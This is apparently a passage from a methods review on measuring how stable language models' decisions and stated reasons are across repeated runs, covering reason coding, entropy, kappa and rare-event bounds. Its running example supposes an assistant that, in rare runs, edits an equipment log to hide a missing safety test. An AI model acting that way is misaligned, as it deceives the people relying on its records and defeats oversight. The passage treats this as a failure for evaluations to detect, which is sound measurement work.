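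Flouro and Chadwick ran small experiments on one model, Qwen3-0.6B. Their work is part of a research programme at the company SparseTech on the compression method that their paper recommends, and they note that a patent is pending. The original model's average consistency was 23.8 percent, and removing about a third of its parameters raised it to 55.9 percent. On a separate set of factual questions, the same compression lowered consistency from 0.44 to 0.23. When asked about the largest planet, the original model gave answers including Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and scored 0.20. The compressed model answered "the largest planet is the sun" to six of ten paraphrases of the question, which gave it a higher score of 0.60.

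## Classifying the reasons and measuring how much they vary

The agreement score uses only the decision at the end of each trace. Measuring how much the reasons vary is harder, because an evaluator must first decide which reasons count as the same, and a trace can weigh several considerations over thousands of words before it reaches a decision. The table of valve traces shows only the result of this work, one main reason per trace. To fill in such a table, an evaluator has to read "a failure could scald the operator" in one trace and "people work next to that boiler" in another, and decide that both mean a risk of injury.

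Researchers have three main ways to make that decision repeatable. A person or a language model can give each reason a label from a fixed list. A program can convert the reasons to numbers and group those that are close together. Or the evaluator can skip grouping and score how similar each pair of texts is.

### Fixed lists of reason codes

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, studied the reasons models give in trolley-type dilemmas, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can save only one of two groups. They read about 100 model responses and found 16 recurring rationales. Eight are consequentialist, judging an act by its results, such as the number of lives saved. The other eight are deontological, appealing to duties or principles such as equal treatment, obeying the law or protecting the vulnerable.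 The researchers then drew five responses to each of 640 dilemmas from nearly every model they tested. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the reasoning in each response under one or more of the 16 rationales.

They summarized the codes as the share of consequentialist rationales minus the share of deontological ones. This difference suits their question about moral theories but measures dispersion poorly, because a model that always cites the number of lives and one that spreads its reasons over all eight consequentialist codes would both score +1.

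A more detailed scheme comes from Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. Their models chose which of two groups to save from death, for example five rich people or four poor people. The list has 17 codes. Some are moral considerations, such as equal moral worth or priority for the disadvantaged. Others describe how the model handled the task, for instance by choosing at random, by going with what felt right, or by picking an option only because the prompt demanded one. The coder gives every code one of three statuses:

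- the trace does not mention the rationale;
- the trace mentions it, but does not clearly act on it;
- the trace claims to base the decision on it.

The coder also names one primary rationale per trace. With these statuses, an evaluator can distinguish a valve trace in which the model brings up loyalty and dismisses it from one in which the model refuses to report because of loyalty. A keyword search would put both traces in the same category.

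The 17 codes were too narrow for other material, so Blandfort and colleagues added six when they moved on to DailyDilemmas, which covers everyday moral choices, and BBQ, which covers social stereotypes. The new codes were general weighing of costs and benefits, duty, preventing harm, honesty, obeying the law, and self-interest. On DailyDilemmas, four of them supplied the primary rationale in 88 percent of 200 traces from DeepSeek V3.2. With only the old list, a coder would have had to put most of those traces under "other", and reasons as different as honesty and preventing harm would have been counted as the same. Missing codes therefore make a model seem steadier than it is. A high share of traces under "other" can reveal missing codes, and on BBQ that share was still 25 percent with the longer list.

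Overlapping codes cause the opposite error. The triage list has one code for outside evidence, including surveys, and another for information in the prompt, including survey results. Two traces that rely on the same survey could receive different primary codes, so the model would seem to have changed its reason. Written rules about which code takes priority reduce this problem.

Knowing the decision may also influence how a coder classifies the reasons. Blandfort and colleagues told their coding model which option was chosen in each trace, but it still recorded some reasons that didn't match the choice. In 38 traces where the smaller group was chosen without any outside influence, it coded saving more lives as the primary rationale. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote 36 of these traces and seems to have confused the two options. Coding a sample of traces twice, once with the decision visible and once with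 it removed, would show whether knowing the decision changes the codes.

### Grouping reasons by embedding

An embedding model converts a piece of text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For vectors $u$ and $v$ it is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have nothing in common. A clustering program then groups nearby vectors, which can turn up reasons that nobody thought to put on a list.

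Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, used clustering to build a list of 60 values. Their material was 1,618 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, together with 51,776 human verdicts and a matching number of model verdicts, each with a written rationale. They proceeded in four steps:

1. A classifier extracted the values from every rationale, which gave 3,783 different expressions.
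2. An embedding model turned each expression into a vector, and a program merged neighbouring vectors into 73 clusters.
3. GPT-4o-mini named each cluster.
4. Five annotators moved misplaced expressions, removed incoherent ones and merged overlapping clusters, which left 60 values.

The final list of 60 values relied heavily on the human annotators. The silhouette score measures how well clusters separate, on a scale from −1 to 1, and Russo and colleagues' best score was 0.09. At that level, many expressions lie about as close to a neighbouring cluster as to their own. Four of the five annotators arrived at the same final list, which is better evidence for the 60 values than the clustering is.

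Embeddings mostly reflect topic, so "loyalty outweighs the false record" and "the false record outweighs loyalty" may end up in the same cluster. The evaluator also has to choose how close two reasons must be to count as the same, and the measured variation depends on that choice.

### The Stability Trap

Shergadwala's study of models that check whether documents follow instructions is the fullest published comparison of stable verdicts and unstable reasons. He invented 80 employee profiles for two workplace applications, one that drafts performance reviews and one that writes statements of career ambition. Four models each wrote a document from every profile, for a total of 320. The same models then judged every document against a list of yes-or-no questions and gave a short justification for each answer. Each model judged each document 90 times at temperature zero, in batches of 5 to 30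 runs.

To compare the justifications, a program first extracted the part that carried the reason. Depending on the question, this was a number, a quoted phrase or the main assertion. The program then embedded these fragments and clustered them. Agreement on verdicts averaged over 99 percent in both applications, while the share of runs in the largest cluster depended on what the judge had to check:

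| What the judge had to check | Runs in the largest group |
|---|---|
| The review has at most 200 words | 19.4% |
| The career statement keeps to its word limit | 29.8% |
| The career statement sounds action-oriented | 35.2% |
| The review encourages improvement | 40.1% |
| The output has exactly the required fields | 71.9% |
| The headline is a punchy slogan | 83.3% |
| The review has at least two project examples | 95.9% |
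| The review contains a set phrase about growth | 99.2% |

The reasons were stable when the judge could copy the evidence from the document, but unstable when it had to count words or choose one example from many. For example, a judge might answer yes in two runs when asked whether a statement was action-oriented, but cite "transform" in the first and "lead" in the second.

Shergadwala argues that the judges made up word counts to support a verdict of "yes". Rough estimation could also explain the varying counts. Counts of 185 and 192 are both under the limit of 200, so a judge that estimated the length roughly would give a different number each time but the same verdict. Testing documents close to the limit would help distinguish the two explanations, because rough estimates should make the verdict vary there. Under either explanation, the stated count is not a reliable measure of the document's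 length.

Shergadwala used one clustering threshold for all questions, tight enough to separate neighbouring word counts, so it probably also separated paraphrases and lowered the scores for questions of style. The number of runs also changed the scores. For the 200-word limit, the largest group held 33.4 percent of runs in batches of five and 19.4 percent when Shergadwala pooled all 90. Small samples exaggerate the largest group, as they do for conclusions. But for whether the output was valid JSON, a standard data format, the share rose from 69.1 to 87.8 percent. The clustering method, DBSCAN, links neighbours in a chain, so extra runs may have filled the gaps between paraphrases and joined separate groups. Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

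The study measured repeatability but did not check the verdicts against correct answers. It used only one wording of the judge's prompt, and its four models (among them Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) are now old. Newer models may count words better, but that would not determine how they choose among many possible examples.

### Similarity scores without groups

Pairwise similarity can be calculated without a list or a clustering threshold. Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, asked DeepSeek-V3 to fill in a 44-question form about one published paper on a computer simulation of shop staff. They ran the same prompt eight times, each in a fresh context, and calculated the cosine similarity of the answers for all 28 pairs of runs.

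The average was 0.664, but it varied with the kind of question. The 23 descriptive questions, such as which data the modellers used, averaged 0.750, while the 13 explanatory questions, which asked why the modellers had made a choice, averaged 0.551. One factual question about the paper's publication details scored 0.921. No single run was an outlier, and the averages for the 28 pairs of runs all lay between 0.631 and 0.700. Siebers and Frantz found nearly the same gap between question types when they compared answers from four different models, with averages of 0.666 for descriptive questions and 0.474 for explanatory ones.

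The question about data that the modellers had not used got the least consistent answers, with an average similarity of 0.355. Papers seldom discuss unused data, so the model had little information to draw on and filled the gap differently each time. The valve prompt also leaves out why the technician signed for a test that nobody ran, and the reasons may differ between traces because the model fills in different explanations.

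Part of the drop from 0.750 to 0.551 may come from phrasing, since there are more ways to word an explanation than a list of data sources. Siebers and Frantz compared one human answer with DeepSeek's and found that both said the question did not apply, but in quite different words. The eight-run result also comes from only one paper and one model. It supports the claim that answers to "why" questions vary more than answers to "what" questions, but it doesn't estimate how often the model changed its actual reason.

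A similarity of 0.551 is also hard to interpret without reference points. An evaluator can set an upper one by having a model paraphrase one reason 20 times and scoring the paraphrases against each other, and a lower one by scoring reasons about the same situation that a person has judged to be different. If the two ranges of scores overlap, the score can't separate new reasons from new wording. Similarity scores are still useful for quickly screening hundreds of situations to find the few worth coding properly.

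### Checking the coder

Coding errors look like variation in the model. Suppose a model gives exactly the same reason in every trace, and a coder picks the right one of 16 codes 85 percent of the time, with mistakes spread evenly over the other 15. Two traces then receive the same code with probability

$$0.85^2 + 15 \times 0.01^2 \approx 0.72$$

so about 28 percent of pairs disagree, although the model never changed its reason.

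The evaluator can measure this noise by coding the same trace more than once. If $D_{\text{diff}}$ is the chance that codes for two different traces disagree, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that two separate codings of one trace disagree, the part due to the traces themselves is

$$D_{\text{traces}} = D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}}$$

In the example above, both terms are 0.28, so the difference is correctly zero. For the 20 valve traces, 74 percent of pairs differed in their main reason. If a second coding changed the label on 3 of the 20 traces, $D_{\text{same}}$ would be 0.15, and about 0.59 of the 0.74 would come from differences between the traces.

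Recoding works only if the codings are independent, so the evaluator should start a fresh call for each one, shuffle the order of the code list and use a temperature above zero. Recoding with a second model from another developer is a stronger test, because two runs of one model share its biases.

Recoding the same traces cannot reveal a mistake that the coder makes every time. If the coder always files "the log must be accurate" under company rules, when the evaluator meant it to go under honesty, it will assign the same wrong label each time. To find such errors, a person has to code a sample of traces without seeing the model's labels. Samway and colleagues did this for responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Their coding model had a precision of 0.845, so about 85 percent of the codes it assigned were also in the human annotation. Its recall was 0.859, so it found about 86 percent of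 the codes in the human annotation. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.820.

Those figures are good enough to compare average profiles across thousands of responses, but less reassuring for 20 traces of one situation, where two or three wrong codes can change the result. They also average over all the codes, so a coder can score well overall while missing a rare reason. If loyalty appears in 5 percent of traces, a random sample of 100 will contain about five examples, too few to test how well the coder detects it. A better sample would add traces that the coder marked with loyalty and some that mention loyalty but did not get the code.

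A second human coder provides a standard for judging a model's coding. If two people who code the same traces agree 80 percent of the time, a model that agrees with each of them 80 percent of the time is doing about as well as the code list allows. Low agreement between people usually means that the definitions need revising.

### Measures for one reason and for several

When each trace has one primary code, the measures for conclusions carry over. The evaluator can report the share of the most common reason, the pairwise disagreement $D$ and the entropy, all calculated on reason codes. Entropy has the drawback that its maximum grows with the number of codes. Normalized entropy divides by that maximum, so that 0 means one reason throughout and 1 means an even spread over all $K$ codes:

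$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_{r} p(r)\log p(r)}{\log K}$$

Russo and colleagues used normalized entropy to compare the variety of values in human and model rationales. Within a single dispute, it averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. If $K$ is 60, these figures correspond to roughly ten and seven equally common values. The gap was widest where people disagreed most about the verdict. Across all disputes combined, the ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions and 35.2 percent of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's.

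The pooled shares include differences between disputes, while the entropy is calculated within each dispute and is closer to what an evaluator of stability would mean by dispersion. The human figure of 0.57 comes from a crowd, with about 32 comments on each dispute. It does not show how much one person's reasons would vary across 32 answers, so it is not a suitable target for a single model.

Normalized entropy is not comparable across different code lists. If the same traces receive the same codes, an entropy of 1.78 bits normalizes to 0.44 on a list of 17 codes and 0.39 on a list of 23, only because the longer list has more unused codes.

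**Fleiss' kappa.** Some agreement happens by chance, particularly when one code is very common. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the average share of pairs that agree, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if the codes were assigned at random in their overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. It works well for checking agreement among several coders. It can also measure agreement among repeated runs, treating each run as a coder, but only over many situations. For a single situation with $k$ runs, the formula gives $-1/(k-1)$ whatever the reasons were, because the same counts determine both $\bar{P}$ and $P_e$.

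Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. On one of Shergadwala's questions, the verdicts agreed 99.80 percent of the time, but kappa was 0.523. He preferred Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and came to 0.996. Suppose two coders look for loyalty in 100 traces. Both find it in one trace, each finds it in one more where the other does not, and neither finds it in the remaining 97. They agree on 98 percent of traces, but kappa is 0.49, while AC1 is 0.98.

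Shergadwala treats the low kappa as a statistical artefact, which is reasonable for verdicts that are nearly all "yes". For rare reasons, though, a low kappa is a fair warning that the coding may be unreliable. The two coders found loyalty in three traces between them and agreed on only one. An evaluator who cares about rare reasons should check kappa, or read those three traces, before trusting the 98 percent agreement.

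**Jaccard overlap.** Many traces give several reasons, and forcing the coder to pick one loses information. In the DailyDilemmas traces, duty came up in about half of all traces but was the primary rationale in only about 14 percent of those without an added influence. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of codes for two traces, their Jaccard overlap is the number of shared codes divided by the number of codes that appear in either:

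$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one trace cites safety and rules and another cites safety and honesty, they share one code out of three, so their Jaccard similarity $J$ is 0.33. The average of $1-J$ over all pairs of traces measures how much the stated reasons vary. A single code can change this measure sharply when traces cite few reasons. For example, if two traces cite only safety, adding rules to one of them cuts $J$ from 1 to 0.5. The average number of codes per trace should therefore be reported with the result.

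Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, used Jaccard overlap to test whether people and models that reach the same moral verdict do so for the same reasons. They selected 500 short cases from ETHICS, a set of moral judgement questions. Three people and seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, judged each case. For some types of case, they also chose from ten moral principles, such as harm, honesty and keeping promises.

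| Overlap in chosen principles | Among people | Among the three frontier models | Between people and all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongdoing | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Excuses for not doing a duty | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |

The people agreed on 88.1 percent of verdicts over the whole set, but their overlap in principles was far lower, even though they worked from the same short list. Each annotator was giving their own reasons, not labelling someone else's text, so this difference is distinct from coding error. The frontier figures compare three different models, not repeated runs of one. The table gives an evaluator a sense of scale, since an average overlap of 0.4 between valve traces would be no lower than the overlap among people who mostly agree on the verdict.

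### Splitting the variation between decisions and reasons

A single entropy for reasons mixes two kinds of variation. Reasons differ partly because the model makes different decisions, which call for different reasons, and partly because it gives different reasons for the same decision. The joint entropy of decisions and reasons separates exactly into the entropy of the decisions and the conditional entropy of the reasons given the decision.

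Let $c$ be the conclusion of a trace and $r$ its primary reason code. The joint entropy is

$$H(R,C) = -\sum_{c,r} p(c,r)\log_2 p(c,r)$$

The probability of a pair is the probability of the conclusion times the probability of the reason given that conclusion, $p(c,r) = p(c)\,p(r \mid c)$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$H(R,C) = -\sum_{c,r} p(c,r)\log_2 p(c) \;-\; \sum_{c,r} p(c,r)\log_2 p(r \mid c)$$

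In the left-hand sum, adding up over the reasons leaves $p(c)$, so that sum is the entropy of the conclusions. The right-hand sum is the entropy of the reasons within each conclusion, averaged with the conclusions' probabilities as weights. Therefore

$$H(R,C) = H(C) + H(R \mid C)$$

Suppose a second assistant runs the valve prompt 20 times. It reports the false record in 18 traces, and gives safety as its main reason in nine of them, honesty in six and company rules in three. In the other two traces it declines to report, both times out of loyalty to the technician. With base-2 logarithms, which give entropy in bits (one bit is about 0.69 nats), the conclusions contribute

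$$H(C) = -(0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 0.47$$

Within the 18 reports, the shares of the three reasons are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which gives an entropy of 1.46 bits. Within the two refusals there is only one reason and the entropy is zero. The weighted average is

$$H(R \mid C) = 0.9 \times 1.46 + 0.1 \times 0 \approx 1.31$$

The total is 0.47 + 1.31 = 1.78 bits. About 74 percent of the variation comes from differences in the reasons given for the same decision.

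The first assistant's 20 traces have a similar total of about 1.98 bits, but 0.88 bits of that come from variation in the conclusions. Judged by the totals alone, the two assistants would seem about equally variable, although the first is much less consistent in what it decides. Splitting the total also shows whether an assistant gives several reasons for the same decision, but not whether that is a fault.

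With only 20 traces, both parts are rough estimates. If one of the two refusals had been a report, $H(C)$ would have been 0.29 bits, and if one more report had been a refusal, it would have been 0.61 bits. The Miller-Madow correction, commonly used because small samples tend to underestimate entropy, adds about 0.11 bits to the total.

The reason part also depends on the code list. If the evaluator splits safety into danger to staff and danger to the public, and the nine safety traces divide five and four, $H(R \mid C)$ rises from 1.31 to 1.76 bits, although the traces are the same and $H(C)$ stays at 0.47. The evaluator should settle the list before comparing two models, ideally after testing it on traces that will not count towards the result.

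### Taking the choice and the reason from one draw

The split works only if each reason comes from the same trace as the decision next to it. If evaluators collect decisions in one set of calls, with a prompt that allows only "report" or "decline", and reasons in another, which some might find easier, they get correct totals for each but can't tell which reason went with which decision. In the second assistant's case, randomly matching decisions with reasons would pair reporting with loyalty about 9 percent of the time, although no trace contained that combination. The entropy would be 2.25 bits instead of 1.78, because random matching removes the link between loyalty and declining.

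Asking a model for its reason after it decides keeps each reason paired with its decision, but can change the reason. Samway and colleagues tested both orders and found that the models' rationales leaned towards duties and principles when they reasoned before choosing, but shifted towards consequences when they explained their choices afterwards. The explanation in a reasoning model's final reply is likewise separate from its trace, so an evaluator who codes replies for some runs and traces for others may mistake this shift for dispersion.

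Filtering for consistency creates another problem. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) describes a simulation of security monitors that sampled each action from the model's probabilities for the two options and discarded any written rationale that contradicted the action. This is sensible in a simulation, but in a measurement of stability it would remove the traces that argue for one option and pick the other, like those from DeepSeek V3.2.

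Each trace's conclusion, codes and any mismatch between them should therefore stay together as one record. The evaluator can calculate an interval for the entropies with a bootstrap, which draws 20 records at random from the original 20, with repeats allowed, recalculates the entropies, and repeats this at least a thousand times. Each draw has to take a whole record, because shuffling the conclusions and reasons separately would break the link between them.

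## Estimating rare divergent samples

Suppose two assistants both report the false record in 99 percent of runs on the valve prompt. In the other 1 percent, one assistant speaks to the technician first, and the other edits the equipment log to hide the missing test. Both have an agreement score of 0.99 and an entropy of 0.056 nats, so neither measure distinguishes them, although the firm could accept the first assistant but not the second. A set of 20 traces probably wouldn't reveal the problem either, because 82 percent of such sets ($0.99^{20}$) contain only reports.

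Rare outputs also occur often when a model has many users. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million output would appear about 2,500 times a day.

### What zero occurrences allow one to say

If a behaviour has probability $p$ in each run, the chance that $n$ independent runs all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. An evaluator who has seen no occurrences can reject any value of $p$ that would make such a clean sample very unlikely. With a cut-off of 5 percent, the largest value that survives solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so

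$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of 100 runs diverges, the 95 percent upper limit on the divergence rate $p$ is 2.95 percent. This limit is the solution to $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, where $n$ is the number of runs. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, so $p_{\text{upper}} \approx 3/n$. This approximation is called the rule of three.

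| Runs without an occurrence | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

These limits are one-sided, so the whole 5 percent risk of error is the risk that the true rate is above the limit. Software that calculates a two-sided 95 percent interval gives an upper limit of 3.6 percent for 100 clean runs.

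The same equation gives the number of runs an evaluator needs in order to see a behaviour at least once with 95 percent probability:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

A behaviour with a rate of 10 percent takes 29 runs, one with a rate of 1 percent 299, and one with a rate of 0.1 percent 2,995. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the formula behind these counts as a stopping rule for calling a rate practically zero. With a tolerance of 1 percent, the rule requires 299 runs in a row in which the behaviour does not occur. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.5 percent passes this test 22 percent of the time. The rule allows this because 0.5 percent is below the tolerance, but an evaluator whose test is passed can claim only that the rate is below 1 percent.

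Some common methods fail when none of the observed samples diverge. Bootstrap resampling of all zeros produces only zeros. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that both the bootstrap interval and the usual t interval then shrink to a single point at zero. Medical statisticians faced this problem decades ago when estimating the risk of complications that had not yet occurred in a trial. Some of those cited in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recommend exact binomial limits or the rule of three.

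The limit applies only to whatever the evaluator sampled. *Scoring What Matters* distinguishes between a single prompt, a fixed set of prompts, and the wider population they came from as targets. If the evaluator runs 100 randomly chosen paraphrases of the valve prompt once each and none produces the behaviour, the result limits the average rate over all such paraphrases to about 3 percent. However, 3 percent of the paraphrases could still produce the behaviour every time.

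Coding errors raise the upper limit further. If the coder detects only 80 percent of the traces that hide the missing test, finding none in 100 traces limits the detected rate to 3 percent and the true rate to about 3.7 percent.

### Small rates over many decisions

If decisions are independent and each diverges with probability $p$, the chance of at least one divergence in $m$ decisions is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^m$$

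If the model diverges in 0.5 percent of decisions, the chance of at least one divergence is 39 percent over 100 decisions and 99.3 percent over 1,000. A test with no divergences is weak evidence that a deployment of the same length will have none. After 100 runs without a divergence, the evaluator can't exclude a rate of 2.95 percent at 95 percent confidence, and at that rate another 100 decisions would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

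Showing that a model is unlikely to diverge even once over a long deployment takes a very large test. To keep the chance of any divergence below 5 percent over 1,000 independent decisions, the divergence rate per decision has to be below about one in 19,500. An evaluator relying only on clean runs would need about 58,400 of them to support a rate that low.

Decisions within one interaction are rarely independent, because they share a context. If an email early in a session makes the assistant protective of the technician, every later decision about them may be biased in their favor. The table assumes that each session contains 1,000 decisions and that the rate of divergence varies between sessions, following a beta distribution (a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1) with a mean of 0.5 percent. The correlation between any two decisions in one session is $\rho$.

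| Correlation $\rho$ | Sessions with at least one divergence | Average number of divergences in those sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 5 |
| 0.01 | 70% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 26 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 1,000 |

All four rows average five divergences per session. Correlation concentrates them in fewer sessions, so the formula that assumes independence overstates the chance that a given session has any divergences and understates how many it can have. The middle column matters more if a single altered log would be a disaster, and the last column matters more if a supervisor would catch one odd decision but not a whole session of them.

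Repeated runs from a blank start contain no information about $\rho$, since each run is its own session. To learn about $\rho$, the evaluator has to sample whole sessions and count each one as a single observation. If a hundred sessions show no divergence, the share of sessions that contain one is at most about 3 percent, whatever the correlation within sessions. This bound assumes that the sessions are independent, which would be false if a shared document or a faulty tool affected all of them.

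### Kinds of reason that have not yet appeared

The bounds so far concern a behaviour that the evaluator named in advance. A model might also give a reason that nobody thought of. The total probability of all the kinds of reason missing from a sample is the missing mass. If kind $u$ has probability $p_u$ and appears $N_u$ times, the missing mass is

$$M = \sum_u p_u\,\mathbf{1}[N_u = 0]$$

It equals the chance that the next trace will contain a new kind of reason. The evaluator can't calculate it directly, because the sum runs over kinds that have not yet appeared. The Good-Turing method estimates it from the kinds that have appeared exactly once. If $f_1$ is the number of such kinds and $n$ the number of traces,

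$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose 50 traces contain nine kinds of main reason, four of which appear only once. The evaluator sets aside each trace in turn and checks whether its reason also appears among the other 49. The reason is new in exactly four of the 50 cases, so the estimated missing mass is 8 percent.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, convert this into an estimate of the total number of kinds. If the $k$ observed kinds cover a share $1 - f_1/n$ of the probability, the estimated total is

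$$\hat{S} = \frac{k}{1 - f_1/n} = \frac{kn}{n - f_1} = \frac{9 \times 50}{46} \approx 9.8$$

The second estimate is much less secure than the first because it assumes that unseen kinds are as common, on average, as observed ones, when they are probably rarer. If each unseen reason had a probability of 1 percent, a missing mass of 8 percent would contain eight of them, for a total of 17. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) contains an example with the same problem. Fifteen model answers fall into six meanings, three of which occur once. Good-Turing estimates the missing mass at 0.20, close to the true value of 0.21. But the example spreads that mass over 21 unseen meanings with a probability of 0.01 each, so the true total is 27 meanings, while the formula for the number of kinds gives 7.5.

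The missing-mass estimate can also be far off in a small sample. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, cite a result that its mean squared error, for the least favourable distribution, is at least about $0.608/n$. With 50 traces, that is a typical error of 11 percentage points, larger than the 8 percent estimate itself. Coder errors can inflate the estimate. If two of the four one-off reasons were misfiled examples of common ones, correcting them would lower it from 8 to 4 percent. A fixed code list can make the estimate too low, because a coder who must choose from 16 labels cannot record a 17th kind of reason.

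The rule of three doesn't carry over to "any reason not yet seen". There could be 30 different reasons with a probability of 3 percent each, and although 100 traces would probably include any particular one, they could easily miss one of the 30. *CITE* (2026), a method for deciding when to stop sampling answers, has a bound that covers every unseen category at once and remains valid whenever the evaluator stops. The bound $U_t$ after $t$ samples is the smallest $u$ for which

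$$\frac{(1-u)^t}{u} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{3}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error allowance for the whole method, a third of which goes to this bound. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 100 samples, it comes to about 6.6 percent, compared with 2.95 percent for one behaviour named in advance. Listing the dangerous conclusions before sampling therefore buys a tighter limit on each of them.

### Why plug-in entropy comes out too low

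The entropy figures for the valve traces were plug-in estimates, which use the observed shares as probabilities. This gives kinds of reason that have not appeared a probability of zero and assigns their share to the kinds that have. If a model had ten equally likely reasons, its true entropy would be $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. On average, a sample of ten traces would contain only 6.5 of the reasons and give a plug-in estimate of 1.77. For the two assistants at the start of this section, whose true entropy is 0.056, 82 percent of evaluators with 20 traces would calculate an entropy of exactly zero.

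McCabe and colleagues start from an estimator that Chao and Shen published in 2003 for measuring the diversity of species. It makes two corrections. It shrinks every observed share $\hat{p}_i$ by the estimated coverage $\hat{C} = 1 - f_1/n$, which leaves room for the unseen kinds. It then divides each term by the chance that a kind of that size would appear in the sample at all, so that each rare kind that did appear also stands in for others that did not:

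$$\hat{H}_{CS} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\hat{C}\hat{p}_i \ln(\hat{C}\hat{p}_i)}{1 - (1 - \hat{C}\hat{p}_i)^n}$$

In the example, the 15 answers fall into six meanings, with counts of 8, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The plug-in entropy is 1.41 nats, and the correction raises it to 1.79. The six meanings have a true combined probability of 79 percent. If that probability is divided among them in the same proportions as in the sample, the true entropy is about 2.27 nats, and the correction makes up a little under half of the plug-in estimate's shortfall.

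The estimator fails when every trace gives a different reason, because the coverage is then zero. McCabe and colleagues' hybrid version avoids this by using a second count of kinds, based on a classifier's scores for whether the answers in each pair entail each other. It takes the larger of the two counts and scales the shares accordingly. They tested it on five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions, with ten answers per question. They approximated the true entropy with an estimate from 100 answers that also used the model's own probabilities. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the mean squared error across models was 1.64 to 2.04 for the plug-in estimate, 0.96 to 1.31 for Chao and Shen's, and 0.69 to 0.83 for the hybrid. The hybrid had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The reference value may be too low, since even 100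 answers can miss rare meanings.

SENECA replaces the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass with a self-consistent one. It tries a value, calculates how much mass a sample of this size would be expected to miss if that value were right, and adjusts the value until the two match. McCabe and Huang tested it on 72 artificial distributions, each with 1,000 samples of size ten. When there were more kinds than observations, SENECA's typical error was 0.49 to 0.60, depending on the family of distributions, compared with 0.81 to 1.39 for the plug-in estimate.

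These gains nearly disappear when researchers use the corrected entropies to detect wrong answers. In McCabe and Huang's test on five language models, SENECA and four other alternatives all did slightly better than the plug-in estimate at ranking wrong answers above right ones, but their scores differed from each other by no more than 0.00055 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split with an estimator called SHADE. With five samples, SHADE's average error in the number of meanings, measured against a reference of 100 answers, was 2.86, compared with 4.18 for a plain count. It also detected wrong answers better, scoring 0.694 against 0.671 for plug-in entropy. With ten samples, plug-in entropy scored higher, at 0.705 against 0.694. Small differences in that comparison deserve little weight, because the paper lists plug-in entropy and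 discrete semantic entropy separately, with quite different scores, although it defines the second as a plug-in calculation.

An evaluator who wants to know how varied a model's reasons are should still prefer a corrected estimate, since ranking answers is a different task. However, the corrections assume that the reasons are grouped correctly. McCabe and colleagues warn that splitting paraphrases into separate groups can raise the entropy estimate by more than the downward bias lowers it. False one-off groups also raise the estimated missing mass, so the correction then adds to the error. There are usually only a few one-off reasons, and checking them by hand is the best protection.

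### Forecasting across prompts

One prompt's rate can't show what will happen over 100,000 different prompts, some of which may be much riskier than any in the test. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, and hydrologists use it to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied it to language models. They call the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, and their forecast has four steps:

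1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p_i$ of each prompt in a test set.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it.
4. Extend the line to the size of the deployment and convert the score back to a probability.

The line is $\ln(1/n) = a\psi + b$, where $1/n$ is the fraction of all prompts that score at least $\psi$, and the slope $a$ is negative. If this line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt by a constant.

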